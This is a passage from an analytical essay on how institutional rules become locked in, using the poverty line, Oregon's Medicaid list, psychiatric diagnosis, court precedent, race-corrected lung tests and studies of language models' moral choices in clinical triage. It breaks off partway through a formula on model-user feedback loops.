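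Many more programmes have come to use the line since then. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) turns the thresholds into simplified "poverty guidelines" for deciding who is eligible for help. HHS lists Medicaid, food stamps, school lunches, Head Start and tax credits for health insurance among the federal programmes that use them. Some state courts use the guidelines to decide who is too poor to pay for a lawyer, and some drug companies and utilities use them for discounts. Each new user makes the line harder to change, an effect economists call increasing returns. Many programmes set their limit at a multiple of the guidelines, such as 185%. A legislature that finds the line too low can choose a bigger multiple, which helps applicants but reduces the pressure to correct the line itself. Some aid doesn't depend on the line, though. The Earned Income Tax Credit, one of the main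 forms of aid to low-paid workers, has its own rules.

A National Academy of Sciences panel proposed a new approach in 1995, but the Census Bureau didn't publish the main alternative, the Supplemental Poverty Measure, until 2011. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Poverty in the United States in 2024* (2026), the supplemental measure bases its thresholds on recent spending on food, clothing, housing, utilities, phone and internet, and adjusts them for local housing costs. It counts tax credits and benefits such as food stamps as income, and subtracts medical bills and the costs of going to work. In 2024, 15.8 million people were poor by the supplemental measure alone and 8 million by the official measure alone. Among people aged 65 and over, the supplemental rate was 15.0% and the official rate 9.9%, largely because older people pay more of their own medical costs.

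The two measures can move in opposite directions. Between 2019 and 2021, the official rate rose from 10.5% to 11.6% while the supplemental rate fell from 11.8% to 7.8%, according to the National Academies' *(Re)Drawing the Line* (2023). The full report behind that summary, *An Updated Measure of Poverty* (2023), recommended that the Census Bureau make the supplemental measure its primary one. Corinth (2023), an economist at the American Enterprise Institute, objected in *The Effects of Elevating the Supplemental Poverty Measure on Government Program Eligibility* that this could have large effects on eligibility and spending without any decision by Congress. Much the same difficulty stopped the revision in 1968, but Corinth has a fair point about who should decide. The newer measure has also had technical problems. In July 2026 the Bureau of Labor Statistics reissued six years of supplemental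 thresholds because of coding errors, according to a note to the Census Bureau's *Poverty in the United States*.

The official measure is still in force in 2026. WBOI's *Family income rose and poverty fell in 2025* (2026) gives the latest poverty rates as 10.2% on the official measure and 13.1% on the supplemental one. In January, the *Annual Update of the HHS Poverty Guidelines* (HHS, 2026) set the guideline for a household of four in most of the country at $33,000. According to the notice, the guidelines still come from the official thresholds and not from the supplemental measure. A 1981 law requires HHS to use the Census Bureau's thresholds and adjust them for consumer prices.

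Whether the poverty line is locked in depends on its use. For statistics, the government easily got round the problem by publishing a second measure beside the first, and researchers who want a series going back to 1959 would probably choose to keep the old one. For eligibility, the line can fairly be called locked in. The reviews of 1973, 1995 and 2023 all recommended a different way of measuring poverty, and *The Development of the Orshansky Poverty Thresholds and Their Subsequent History* (Fisher, 1992) cites a Gallup poll, reported in 1990, in which Americans put the line 24% higher on average than the government did. But replacing the line would mean deciding who gains and who loses in dozens of programmes at once.

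### Oregon's list of treatments

Oregon's legislature tried to make a moral choice openly. In 1989 it set up a commission to rank medical treatments for Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people on low incomes. The state would pay for treatments from the top of the list down until the money ran out. It hoped to cover more people by covering fewer treatments.

For its first draft, in 1990, the commission had a computer rank about 1,600 pairs of conditions and treatments by cost per unit of benefit. The benefit was the expected improvement in quality of life, on a scale from 0 to 1, multiplied by the number of years it would last. A telephone survey of about 1,000 Oregonians supplied the weights for different symptoms and limitations.

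The results appalled many people, including the commissioners. David Hadorn, a physician, published some of the figures in the *Journal of the American Medical Association* in 1991. Capping a tooth cost about $38 and brought an improvement of 0.08 for four years. Surgery for an ectopic pregnancy, which can kill the woman if doctors leave it untreated, cost $4,015 and brought an improvement of 0.71 for 48 years. The cost per unit of benefit was almost the same:

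Tooth cap: 38 ÷ (0.08 × 4) ≈ 119

Surgery: 4,015 ÷ (0.71 × 48) ≈ 118

The tooth cap ranked one place above the surgery on the commission's unrounded figures. The surgery does about a hundred times as much good for each patient but also costs about a hundred times as much. The formula used only the ratio of cost to benefit, so it treated a hundred capped teeth as equal to one woman's life. Most people think a doctor's duty to save a life when possible outweighs any number of capped teeth. Defenders of the method blamed the ranking on poor cost data and overly broad treatment categories. Better data would have moved many items on the list, but the formula would still have added up small benefits in the same way.

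The commission dropped the computed order. It sorted treatments into 17 broad categories, put the treatment of acute, life-threatening conditions near the top, and then moved individual treatments by hand where the result still looked wrong. The list it published in 1991 had 709 items, and cost played a much smaller part in the ranking.

Oregon also needed federal permission to run Medicaid this way, and in August 1992 the administration of George H. W. Bush refused it. Federal officials argued that the plan could violate the Americans with Disabilities Act. The survey had asked the public to rate life with various limitations, so a treatment that saved someone's life but left them disabled might rank lower. Oregon removed those ratings and revised the ranking again. The Clinton administration approved the plan in March 1993, with conditions, and it began in February 1994.

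The 1990 draft was easy to abandon because nothing depended on it yet. No clinic had hired staff around it, and no patient had gained or lost a treatment. The commission had also published the ranking, so a person with no training in health economics could see a tooth cap above emergency surgery and ask why. That would have been much harder if the state had built the same formula into software that approved or refused one claim at a time. The objection about disability was less obvious from the list, and an outside body with the power to reject the plan had to force that change.

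### Homosexuality in the psychiatric manual

The American Psychiatric Association listed homosexuality as a disorder in the first two editions of its diagnostic manual, published in 1952 and 1968. Psychiatrists wrote the classification for their own use, but employers, the armed forces and immigration officials relied on the idea of illness when they turned gay people away.

Gay activists disrupted the association's annual meeting in San Francisco in 1970 and afterwards won places on its panels. At the 1972 meeting, a gay psychiatrist, John Fryer, spoke in a mask and under a false name because he feared for his career. Research also supported the activists' case. In the 1950s the psychologist Evelyn Hooker had given personality tests to gay and heterosexual men who were not psychiatric patients, and experts who read the results could not tell which men were gay.

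Robert Spitzer, a member of the association's committee on classification, turned the dispute into a question about what a mental disorder is. He proposed that a condition should count as a disorder only if it regularly causes distress or impairs a person's ability to function. Many gay people had neither problem. The association's board voted in December 1973 to remove homosexuality from the manual. Opponents gathered enough signatures to force a membership vote, and in 1974, 58% of voters upheld the decision.

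The question put to the vote was partly moral, which weakens the critics' complaint that doctors should not settle scientific questions by vote. Hooker's results were evidence about whether gay men were psychologically impaired, and a vote could not change them. But whether a condition that harms nobody should count as an illness because most people do not share it is a moral question, and the earlier editions had assumed an answer without a vote.

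The 1973 change was only partial. The board replaced the old diagnosis with a new one for people who were distressed by their orientation, and a version of it stayed in the manual until 1987. The World Health Organization's international classification listed homosexuality as a disorder until member states approved a new edition in 1990. That edition still had a category for distress about sexual orientation, which remained until the next edition took effect in 2022. In the United States, the Surgeon General told federal doctors in 1979 to stop certifying gay immigrants as mentally ill, but Congress did not repeal the ban on their entry until 1990, 17 years after psychiatrists had withdrawn the reason for it.

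The activists had a great advantage over the people who wanted to raise the poverty line because a single association owned the manual and had a procedure for changing it. They knew whose meetings to attend. A professional body in that position can change a rule for many users at once, as American kidney specialists did in 2021 when they recommended an eGFR equation that does not use race.

### How courts overrule themselves

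In legal systems that follow precedent, a court's answer to a legal question binds the courts below it. A supreme court normally follows its own past decisions too, even if its present judges would have decided differently. This practice has the usual advantages of fixed rules, but it can also let a mistake last a long time.

A lawyer who faces an unhelpful precedent can try to distinguish it by showing that the facts of the new case differ in a way that matters. Any court can accept that argument, and the old rule stays in force for other cases. The lawyer can instead ask the court to overrule the precedent and replace it with a new rule. A lower court cannot overrule a higher court's decision, so the challenger may have to lose several times before reaching a court that can.

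The US Supreme Court says it needs more than an error to overrule a precedent. The justices also consider how good the original reasoning was, whether lower courts can apply the rule consistently, whether facts or other areas of law have changed since, and how far people have relied on it. They tend to be more cautious when the precedent interprets a statute, because Congress can correct the mistake with a new law.

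In 1964 the US Supreme Court ruled that a patent holder could not collect royalties for use after the patent expired. Stephen Kimble, who had invented a Spider-Man toy, asked the Court to abandon that rule in *Kimble v. Marvel* (2015). The majority accepted that the rule might rest on bad economics but kept it, because Congress had left it alone for half a century and companies might have relied on it when writing contracts. But three years later, in *South Dakota v. Wayfair*, the Court overruled two precedents that had stopped states from making a seller collect sales tax unless it had a physical presence in the state. Online shopping had greatly changed the effect of that rule. Congress could have changed that rule too, as the four dissenting justices pointed out.

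The method leaves judges a lot of discretion. In 1992 the Court went through a list of such considerations and kept the central part of *Roe v. Wade*, the 1973 decision that protected a right to abortion. In 2022, with different judges, it went through a similar list and overruled both *Roe* and the 1992 decision. But the method does guarantee a public record, because judges have to say what the old rule was, why they are keeping or dropping it, and how they considered the people who relied on it. Judges who disagree can publish their reasons too, and later challengers can build on them. For example, one judge dissented when the Court approved racial segregation on trains in 1896, and in 1954 the Court rejected segregation in public schools. Nobody at the clinic can look up the reasons for the threshold of 60 in this way.

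A court can also decide how hard its rules are to change. Britain's highest court, then the House of Lords, held in 1898 that its own past decisions bound it, so only Parliament could correct them. In 1966 it announced that it would depart from an earlier decision when that seemed right, though it did so sparingly.

### Comparing the four

| | Poverty line | Oregon's first list | Psychiatric diagnosis | Court precedent |
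|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who chose it | A government economist, then agencies that adopted her lower figures | A state commission, using a formula and a survey | A professional association | Judges in an earlier case |
| What depended on it | Eligibility for dozens of programmes, and a long statistical series | Almost nothing | Treatment, jobs, military service, immigration | Later rulings, contracts, other laws |
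| Who tried to change it | Officials and expert panels | The commission itself, then federal officials | Activists and some psychiatrists | People with a case to bring |
| What decided the result | The cost of disturbing programmes, and later a statute | Results that people could see were wrong, and a federal veto | Votes by a body with clear authority | A majority of judges, who had to give reasons |

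The successful challengers could turn to a body that had the power to change the rule and a duty to answer them. This explains the different results better than the quality of the arguments does. By 1973 officials had a workable plan for updating the poverty line, but the government did not adopt it. The Bureau of the Budget could have raised the line in 1968, but it had no duty to reconsider it afterwards, and poor families had no procedure for making it do so. Institutions' dependence on a rule also mattered, though it did not make change impossible. Many institutions relied on the psychiatric diagnosis when the association removed it, and some kept using it for years.

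Four chosen cases cannot show how often rules outlast their reasons. Nor can they show which of these differences matters most, because several things vary at once. For example, a higher poverty line would have directly cost the government money, while the psychiatrists' vote cost it almost nothing, and that alone might explain the contrast. All four cases come mainly from the United States, and people made the decisions in each, so they are only indirect evidence about software. They are also well documented because people fought over them, and few historians would have written about the poverty line if officials had quietly recalculated it every ten years.

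## Judging how hard an assumption will be to change

A reviewer who finds a suspect assumption needs to know what makes it hard to change. It may be written into a supplier's contract or a statute, but different people control these, and changing the contract may take weeks while changing the statute may take years. An institution can check separately for each of five common causes of entrenchment.

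The easiest kind of entrenchment to see is dependence on the output. The clinic's staffing plan, its insurer's payments and the regional health office's statistics all use the number of patients who score above 60. When an output is entrenched in this way, it appears in documents that have nothing to do with the software. To measure the dependence, the practice manager can list every system, report, contract and law that uses the score, and note who would have to agree to change each one and how long that would take. The slowest entry matters more than the length of the list, because someone can correct ten spreadsheets in an afternoon, while a single statute has helped keep the American poverty line in place since 1981.

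Supplier contracts are a problem when the clinic has to ask, and usually pay, before anyone alters a setting. The manager can request two quotes, one for changing the threshold and one for leaving with all the clinic's data in a usable form. Bellanca (2026), in *When Frontiers Do Not Convert*, proposes a way to measure dependence on a supplier across a whole institution. The institution gives each of its projects a weight for importance and estimates how much of each project runs through the supplier. Suppose the clinic gives patient scoring a weight of 0.5, appointments 0.3 and billing 0.2, and the supplier handles 80% of the scoring, half of the appointments and none of the billing:

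supplier's share = (0.5 × 0.8) + (0.3 × 0.5) + (0.2 × 0) = 0.55

Bellanca's paper is theoretical, and the inputs would be rough guesses, so the figure is probably most useful for comparing one year with the next. It may well rise because, as Bellanca points out, high switching costs can push new projects towards an institution's existing supplier.

Staff also lose skills that they no longer use. After ten years, the clinic may employ nurses who have never chosen patients without a score. A warning sign is that staff explain a decision by quoting the score. To check, the manager can give several nurses twenty old records with the scores hidden and ask whom they would enrol and why. Technical staff need a test too, such as being timed while they change the threshold in a copy of the system. The Dutch agencies whose decision rules had become "virtually untraceable" would have found such a change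 difficult.

Some parties profit from the current rule, such as a contractor who keeps part of what the rule saves an insurer. To find them, the institution can rerun last year's cases under a different rule and add up what each party would have gained or lost. How the losses are distributed matters more than the total, because a supplier that would lose a tenth of its income has good reason to hire lawyers, while a thousand patients who would each gain a little may never hear about the proposal.

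Finally, an institution's own data can seem to confirm the rule. This is the hardest cause to notice, because anyone who checks the rule against the records will think it works.

### How an early lead becomes hard to reverse

The economist Brian Arthur worked out how dependence can build up from almost nothing. In *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989), he modelled increasing returns by having people choose between two technologies, each of which improves as more people use it. He had described the model in more detail in a working paper, *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (1983).

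Suppose that hospitals choose one after another between two scoring systems, A and B. Half of them naturally prefer A and half prefer B, and they arrive in random order. A hospital that prefers B values it 10 units more than A, leaving other users aside. Each existing user of a system adds 0.5 to its value, perhaps because the supplier has fixed more faults. For this hospital:

value of A = 0.5 × users of A

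value of B = 10 + 0.5 × users of B

It chooses A when the value of A is higher. Subtracting 0.5 × users of B from both sides and dividing by 0.5 gives:

users of A − users of B > 10 ÷ 0.5 = 20

If A has 50 users and B has 35, A is worth 25 and B is worth 27.5, so the hospital buys B. If A has 60 users and B still has 35, A is worth 30 and the hospital buys A, although it would have preferred B if nobody else had bought either. The hospital switches to A when A's lead in users exceeds the strength of the hospital's preference for B divided by the gain per user.

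The other hospitals prefer A by 10 units in the same way. While neither system leads by more than 20 purchases, every hospital buys the one it prefers, and the lead goes up and down at random. Eventually one system passes that threshold, after an average of 441 purchases with these numbers, and every hospital from then on buys the leading system. Nobody could have predicted the winner from the hospitals' preferences, because the two groups were the same size. If extra users had instead made a system less attractive, perhaps by raising its running costs, hospitals would have tended to buy whichever system was behind, and the market would have stayed roughly even.

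In the model, the subsidy needed to persuade a hospital that prefers B to buy B grows with A's lead. It must exceed 5 units when A leads by 30, and 40 units when A leads by 100. Arthur concludes that small subsidies have no effect once one technology is well ahead. An estimate of the cost of switching therefore goes out of date quickly while a system is still spreading.

Arthur made several simplifying assumptions:

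- Each buyer knows what both systems are currently worth, has to choose when its old equipment wears out, and keeps its choice for good.
- Buyers gain from earlier purchases only, so they don't try to guess what others will do later.
- Nobody owns either technology, so no supplier can cut its price or make it difficult to leave.
- Every new user adds the same amount of value, however many there are already.

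Hospital software doesn't meet most of these conditions. Suppliers own it and compete on price, and hospitals sometimes switch. If the gain from extra users levels off, both systems can survive. Other departures from the model make lock-in worse, and Arthur notes in the 1989 article that buyers' expectations about one another can strengthen it. The model also describes competition between whole products, so a moral assumption such as a threshold is adopted with whichever product wins, even if no buyer considered it.

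Pierson's *Increasing Returns, Path Dependence, and the Study of Politics* (2000) extended the argument to political institutions. Pierson uses "path dependence" narrowly, for processes in which each step in one direction makes another step in that direction more attractive. Following Arthur's later work, he lists four sources of increasing returns: setting something up costs a lot, people get better at using it, it is worth more when others use it too, and people back whatever they expect to win. All four apply to rules as well as machines. An insurer that has trained its staff on one set of codes, and whose hospitals use the same codes, has little reason to try another.

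The economists Liebowitz and Margolis doubted that avoidable mistakes of this kind last long. They argued that if a better technology will eventually be profitable, an investor can fund it now and profit later. Pierson accepts that this may often work in markets but thinks the argument has little force in politics. Nobody can patent a fairer disability rule or raise money against its future benefits. Public agencies face little competition, politicians often plan only as far as the next election, and many institutions make change difficult on purpose. Whoever wins a dispute can also use their authority to rewrite the rules in their favour. And politics is so complicated that people may disagree for years about whether a policy has failed. These are reasons to expect public institutions to get locked into mistakes, but they don't show how common this is. American psychiatrists, after all,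 removed a diagnosis that employers and immigration officials had relied on for two decades.

David Collingridge described the resulting problem, known as the dilemma of control, in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, people can change it easily but can't yet tell what harm it will do. By the time they can see the harm, so much depends on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. The clinic could easily have replaced 60 with 50 in its first week, but it had no missed patients to learn from yet. Institutions can sometimes reduce the problem by checking results before anyone relies on them. Oregon's commissioners saw that their list ranked tooth caps above emergency surgery while it was still a draft.

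### How data can confirm a rule that is wrong

Predictive policing software uses past crime records to decide where to send officers. Those officers then record the crimes they see, and the software learns from the new records. Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, showed what can go wrong with a model that uses coloured balls in an urn. It has one police officer and two areas, A and B:

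1. The urn contains red balls for area A and black balls for area B, in proportion to the crimes on record.
2. Each morning someone draws a ball, puts it back, and sends the officer to the matching area.
3. If the officer sees a crime there, the urn gets another ball of that colour. Nobody records anything in the other area.
4. The next morning's draw uses the new mix.

Suppose first that both areas have the same crime rate. The mix of balls eventually settles, but it can settle at almost any ratio, depending on the starting balls and luck in the early draws, so running the software for longer doesn't reveal that the rates are equal.

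Now suppose the officer sees a crime on 10% of visits to A and 11% of visits to B. If the urn starts half red and half black, about 47.6% of the new balls are red, which is A's correct share of the crime. But once the urn as a whole is 47.6% red, the officer visits A less often than B, and only about 45.2% of the new balls are red. The same small difference now counts twice, first in how often the officer finds crime and again in where the officer goes. This continues until, in the long run, the officer goes only to B.

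Ensign and colleagues simulated police allocation using data on drug crime in Oakland, California. They took the two areas with the most recorded incidents, 609 and 379, and used estimates of actual drug use as the true crime rates. By those estimates, the first area should have received 56.7% of the police, but in the simulation it ended up with all of them. Adding crimes reported by residents brought the share closer to 56.7% but did not fully correct it. In simulations of PredPol, a commercial product, the allocations varied wildly from run to run and did not settle at the right share.

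The researchers' remedy is to discard some of the records. If officers spend 90% of their time in A, the police drop 90% of the incidents that officers discover there and 10% of those they discover in B. This cancels the effect of patrolling A more often, and in the simulations both the urn and PredPol moved towards the correct shares. However, the researchers assume that officers and residents record crime at its true rate, and they acknowledge considerable evidence against this. Without that assumption, the remedy may not work. They also assume that an area's share of the police should match its share of the crime, which is a moral assumption. A city might prefer to send officers wherever residents ask for them.

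The clinic could create a similar loop. Its nurses phone the enrolled patients every week, so they hear about and record more of those patients' problems. If the supplier then retrains the score on the clinic's records, patients who scored above 60 will look sicker than before and patients who scored below 60 will look healthier. A sign of such a loop is that the institution has good information only about the people it selected. To measure the effect, the clinic can pick 50 patients below the threshold at random, assess them as thoroughly as it assesses enrolled patients, and compare the results with their scores.

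### Race correction in lung-function tests

Most of these causes appear in the history of spirometry, a common lung test. The patient blows into a spirometer, which measures how much air the lungs can push out and how fast. The doctor compares the result with a prediction for a healthy non-smoker of the same age, height and sex. For a long time the prediction also depended on race. Doctors usually treat a result from 80% to 120% of the prediction as normal.

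The practice goes back to the 1850s, when Samuel Cartwright, a Southern physician, used spirometer readings to claim that Black people had weaker lungs and to defend keeping them enslaved. According to *Eliminating Algorithmic Racial Bias in Clinical Decision Support Algorithms*, which discusses tests used by the US Veterans Health Administration, race entered the calculations through assumptions about innate differences, although pollution in childhood, nutrition and unequal health are more plausible explanations.

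*Research race-specific reference values and lung function impairment, breathlessness and prognosis* explains that older equations multiplied the prediction by 0.88 for Black patients and 0.94 for Asian patients. If the prediction for a White man is 4 litres, the prediction for a Black man of the same age and height would be 3.52 litres. If each man blows 2.9 litres, the doctor investigates the White man, who scores 72.5% of his prediction, but not the Black man, who scores 82% of his. Equations published in 2012 replaced the fixed factors with separate data for each group, but they still predicted lower values for Black patients.

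The moral assumption is that a group's lower average is normal for that group and needs no treatment or compensation. If bad air caused part of the difference, the equation counts that damage as normal. The data also tend to support the assumption, because researchers build such equations from people who seem healthy. If more of the Black volunteers have mild, undiagnosed damage, that damage lowers their group's average and so looks normal.

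In 2022 the Global Lung Function Initiative, the international group that produced the 2012 equations, published a version that does not use race. The American Thoracic Society recommended it in 2023. *Pediatric Pulmonology Year in Review 2024* points out that the new equation is a weighted average of the old race-specific ones, so it is "race-neutral" only in how doctors use it.

In 2024 Diao and colleagues estimated what would happen if the whole United States switched. According to Institute for Public Accuracy's *Assessing Race-Neutral Tests for Lung Function*, the change could alter lung-impairment findings for 12.5 million people, medical impairment ratings for 8.16 million, eligibility for certain jobs for 2.28 million and military disability pay for 413,000. The effects differ sharply by race:

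| Use of the test | Black people | White people |
|---|---|---|
| Findings of impairment without blocked airways | Up 141% | Down 69% |
| Eligibility for firefighting | 754,000 adults could lose it | 1.27 million adults could gain it |
| Veterans' disability pay, per year | Up about $1.1 billion | Down about $0.5 billion |

The firefighting figures include many people who would never apply for such a job, but they still show that a worse score can help or harm the same person. The same equation might give a Black veteran more money and cause a Black applicant to the fire service to be turned away. In surgery, a worse score could spare a patient a dangerous operation or deny them one that would have cured their cancer.

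Diao and colleagues found that the two sets of equations predicted symptoms, hospital visits and deaths about equally well, so overall accuracy gives little reason to prefer either. A smaller study, *Lung Function Trajectory Using Race-Specific vs Race-Neutral Global Lung Function Initiative Coefficients*, compared Black patients whom the new equation moved from normal to abnormal with Black patients classified as abnormal under both equations. The two groups' lung function followed a similar course. This favours the new equation, though the patients all came from one medical centre. Neither result settles how much impairment should qualify someone for compensation.

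The national totals are also uncertain. The Department of Veterans Affairs has questioned them, according to the Association of Health Care Journalists' *How to cover the new race-free lung function calculator*. *Adopting Global Lung Function Initiative Reference Equations Alters Pulmonary Function Testing Interpretation* notes that the effect on any one laboratory depends on which equations it used before. But the direction of the change for Black patients is fairly consistent. An earlier comparison, *Global, Race-Neutral Reference Equations and Pulmonary Function Test Interpretation*, found that the new equation raised the number of Black patients classified as having restricted lungs by nearly 40%.

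Adoption of the new equations has been uneven. In *Efforts Underway to End Race Based Lung Function Assessments*, the hospital group Mass General Brigham reports that it and the University of California, San Francisco, have switched and that other health systems are following. The same announcement describes a 2025 article that also calls for a remedy for people whose disability ratings or workers' compensation may have been too low under the old equations. Some spirometers lack the new values, which Diao blames partly on inertia, according to the Institute for Public Accuracy.

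Judged by the five causes, the equation itself looks fairly easy to change. Technicians carry out the test in the same way, so they need little new skill, and a respected professional body has already chosen the replacement. Supplier dependence is a moderate obstacle, because some laboratories need new software for their machines. The uses of the result are harder to change, because disability schedules, job standards and insurance premiums have their own cutoffs, and the people who set them may have to reconsider them. Employers and insurers who pay for lung damage would owe more to some workers and less to others, so a reviewer would need to know whom an organisation covers before predicting whether it will resist.

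### Whether AI fixes medicine's ideas about illness

The lung equations contained one questionable idea that doctors could name and remove. *Contributory Injustice, Epistemic Calcification, and the Use of AI Systems in Healthcare* (Hardalupas, 2024) argues that AI can fix in place the whole framework through which medicine understands an illness, a process Hardalupas calls "epistemic calcification". A healthy framework stays in use because people can adapt it to new findings, whereas a calcified one stays in use unchanged because institutions have built it into their daily work.

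Hardalupas gives technical and social causes for assumptions becoming fixed. A developer who trains a system on labelled examples must choose the labels in advance. The choice of data also limits what counts as evidence, so a program that diagnoses skin conditions from photographs uses no information about how the skin feels to the patient. Companies want one product they can sell everywhere, staff trust software too readily, and hospitals are slow to replace old systems. Patients who understand their condition differently then have even less chance of changing the official understanding. For example, research behind diagnostic tools for autism often describes autistic people as socially abnormal and relies on carers and clinicians more than on autistic people themselves. Patients can notice what medicine misses, as they did when they described and named long COVID while many doctors had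 no category for it.

On this view, a better label is not enough, because even if the American care programme had predicted illness instead of cost, patients would still have had no say in what counts as need.

The argument is conceptual, and Hardalupas does not compare hospitals that use AI with similar hospitals that don't. Race correction lasted for generations before machine learning reached the clinic, which suggests that professional habit can do much to entrench an assumption without AI. Software might even speed up change, since a laboratory can install a new equation faster than it can retrain every doctor. But the study of the American care programme supports part of Hardalupas's case, because doctors there did little to correct the scores.

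How hard an assumption will be to change depends largely on how much discretion staff keep once the software is introduced. Scholars of public administration have often assumed that automation takes discretion away. Researchers tested this with survey answers and factual data from 549 Dutch inspectors, treating the inspectors' enforcement style separately from their sense of their own discretion. A hospital should also separate behavior from perception, because nurses may feel free to overrule a score and almost never do it, or complain about the software while quietly working around it. It is useful to ask nurses about their discretion, but the hospital should also count how often their decisions differ from the score.

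### An assessment sheet

A reviewer can fill in one sheet for each assumption, with a name, a date or a price in every row where possible. Adding the rows into a total would be misleading because one statute can block a change that is easy in every other way, so it makes sense to begin with the hardest row.

| Cause | What to find out | Easier to change | Harder to change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dependence | Who has to agree, and how long would they take? | The institution can decide alone | A legislature or several outside bodies have to act |
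| Supplier contract | What would a change cost, and can the data leave? | Staff can edit the setting themselves | Only the supplier can edit it, or the data are not portable |
| Staff skill | Can staff decide twenty old cases without the score? | They can, and they give reasons | They cannot, or nobody can find the rule in the code |
| Profit | Who would lose, and how much each? | Many people would lose a little | A few would lose a lot and have a say in the decision |
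| Data | What happens to people whom the system turns away? | Staff regularly check a random sample | Nobody knows |

The answers go out of date as more people come to rely on the system, so the institution should fill in the sheet again before it renews a contract or connects another system to the score.

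## Language models used by many institutions at once

Suppose the clinic replaces its scoring software with a large language model, a general-purpose program that has learned from a vast amount of text how to continue text it is given. The manager gives the model the patients' notes and asks who should get a place on the support programme, and it returns a list of names with a paragraph of reasons for each. There is no longer a cutoff of 60. The model still tends to favour some patients over others, but that tendency is spread across billions of numbers, so nobody can look it up in a settings file.

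Much of the tendency comes from a late stage of training, in which raters compare the model's answers and the developer adjusts the model to give more of the answers the raters prefer. Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Position*, note that this method largely treats disagreement between raters as noise to average away. If six raters in ten would treat the sickest patient first and the other four would treat the patient likely to live longest, the model may learn to give the majority's answer nearly every time. The developer may never have thought about clinics, yet the same model can serve thousands of hospitals, insurers and public agencies. An investigator has to give the model test cases and record its choices to find out what it favours.

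### Who gets the kidney

*Who Gets the Kidney?* (Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) asked nine models from 2024 and 2025 to choose between two patients who needed the same kidney, and compared their answers with choices people had made in earlier studies. The cases leave out medical matching and the other rules of real allocation, so the results are evidence about values and not about how a transplant service would perform.

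In the first experiment, the patients differed in age, how much they drank and how many family members depended on them. Like most people, the models generally chose the younger patient or the lighter drinker to get the kidney. Most people also favoured the patient with more dependants, but Claude 3.5 Haiku favoured the patient with fewer. GPT-4o and two DeepSeek models matched the majority when the patients differed only in dependants, but not when they also differed in age and drinking.

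A second experiment used eight kinds of patient, each aged 30 or 70, a rare or heavy drinker, and either healthy or with skin cancer in remission. The 289 human participants generally gave age more weight than drinking, and many of the models did the reverse. Some models followed one attribute without exception, so a learned tendency can evidently be as rigid as a written rule. Both DeepSeek models chose the 30-year-old every time, and Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.3 always chose the rare drinker. People were more flexible, and might choose the older patient if the younger one drank heavily and had had cancer.

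The models also made the same choices as people in cases where over 90% of people agreed. In cases designed to divide opinion, most models often chose the patient the majority turned down. They gave more weight than people did to the years of life a transplant would add and the hours a patient would work afterwards, and less to time on the waiting list.

A model that disagrees with the majority isn't necessarily wrong, since a patient without children could fairly object to a rule that favours parents. The models' lack of hesitation is harder to defend. Across the first set of cases, people went against the majority choice 17.3% of the time, while the models' figures ranged from 0.2% to 6.2%. When flipping a coin was also an option, people used it across most of the cases and the models hardly ever did. Replacing the coin with "I need more information", or with a statement that both patients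 deserved the kidney, changed the rate of indecision for a couple of models, but it remained rare.

The study compares a crowd with a single model asked many times. Dickerson and colleagues defend this comparison by arguing that institutions would use a model the same way, putting case after case to one system. One person asked many times might be just as consistent, but patients who see a hundred doctors with firm views of their own still meet a range of views, which they would lose if all the doctors followed one model.

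The researchers then tried fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on a small set of examples. They trained four models on 3,960 choices by 132 people and tested them on other choices by the same people. The best, Qwen 3 14B, predicted 58% of the choices correctly before the training and 77% after it. With the coin as a third option, its score rose from 45% to 66%. The models learned to flip the coin, but more than 60% of their flips came in cases where the person had made a choice, and they missed more than three-quarters of the cases where the person had flipped.

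A decision tree, a chart of yes-or-no questions, did about as well as the best fine-tuned model, with 78% and 64%. A hospital that wants software to follow its community's choices may therefore be better off with the tree, because staff can see which question to change.

### Advice about individual patients

Hospitals are more likely to ask a model for advice about one patient than to let it decide who gets an organ. *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (Chandak, Alkin and colleagues, 2026) tested this kind of advice with 50 cases, each with two medically reasonable options that favour different values. In one, the doctor must decide whether to hold a psychiatric patient against their will. Twenty-five American doctors answered every case once, and 12 models answered every case ten times.

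The doctors often disagreed, with no more than 70% choosing the same option in 24 of the 50 cases. In 82% of cases, a typical model gave the same answer at least nine times out of ten, and it was just as consistent in the cases that divided the doctors. The written advice usually discussed values on both sides before recommending one option. A patient could easily think from this that the model might have recommended either option, although asking again would rarely have produced a different recommendation.

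The researchers used each model's choices to estimate how much weight it gave to the patient's wishes, the patient's good, the avoidance of harm, and justice. Eight of the 12 models were within the range found among the doctors. The other four, GPT 5.2, Grok 4, Kimi K2 and Sonar Pro, gave the patient's wishes between 6% and 13% of the total weight, compared with 44% for the doctors as a group.

These percentages are less certain than they look, because they depend on which values the researchers attached to each option. When other doctors relabelled the options, the order of the four values stayed the same for only two of the 12 models. The comparison with the original doctors changed less, and three of the four outliers were still the furthest from them. Those doctors were volunteers, recruited mainly through academic hospitals, and OpenAI paid for part of the research.

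Wording had a small effect on the answers. When the researchers rephrased the morally important sentences in a case, fewer than 9% of answers changed, compared with 3% when they repeated the case unchanged. Reversing the values in those sentences changed 23% of answers. *Untangling Input Language from Reasoning Language* (2026) found that models judged stories more leniently in Chinese, though their order of moral priorities stayed much the same. A clinic whose patients write in several languages could therefore end up applying different standards without anyone having decided to.

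### How a model and its users can mislead each other

The clinic's old score could learn from records it had helped to shape. A language model can likewise learn from opinions it has helped to shape, if its developer trains new versions on what users write. In *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) worked out when such a loop would lead a whole population to a false belief.

Their mathematical model has N members: one language model and N − 1 users. Each member estimates the same unknown number.

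1. Each user takes a new measurement, which contains some random error, and averages it with earlier ones.
2. The user combines this average with the language model's latest estimate. The user's trust in the language model is λ₂, where 0 means ignoring its estimate and 1 means taking its stated confidence at face value.
3. The language model combines the estimates of all the users, and its trust in each of them is λ₁.
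4. The users see the new combined estimate, and the cycle starts again.

In the second step, users mistakenly treat the language model's estimate as independent evidence. It already contains their own earlier estimates, so they count those twice.

To see when this does lasting damage, suppose that every user becomes one unit more confident for no good reason. The language model adds up N − 1 contributions of λ₁, so its confidence rises by (N − 1) × λ₁. Each user then takes on a share λ₂ of that rise:

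extra confidence that returns to each user = (N − 1) × λ₁ × λ₂

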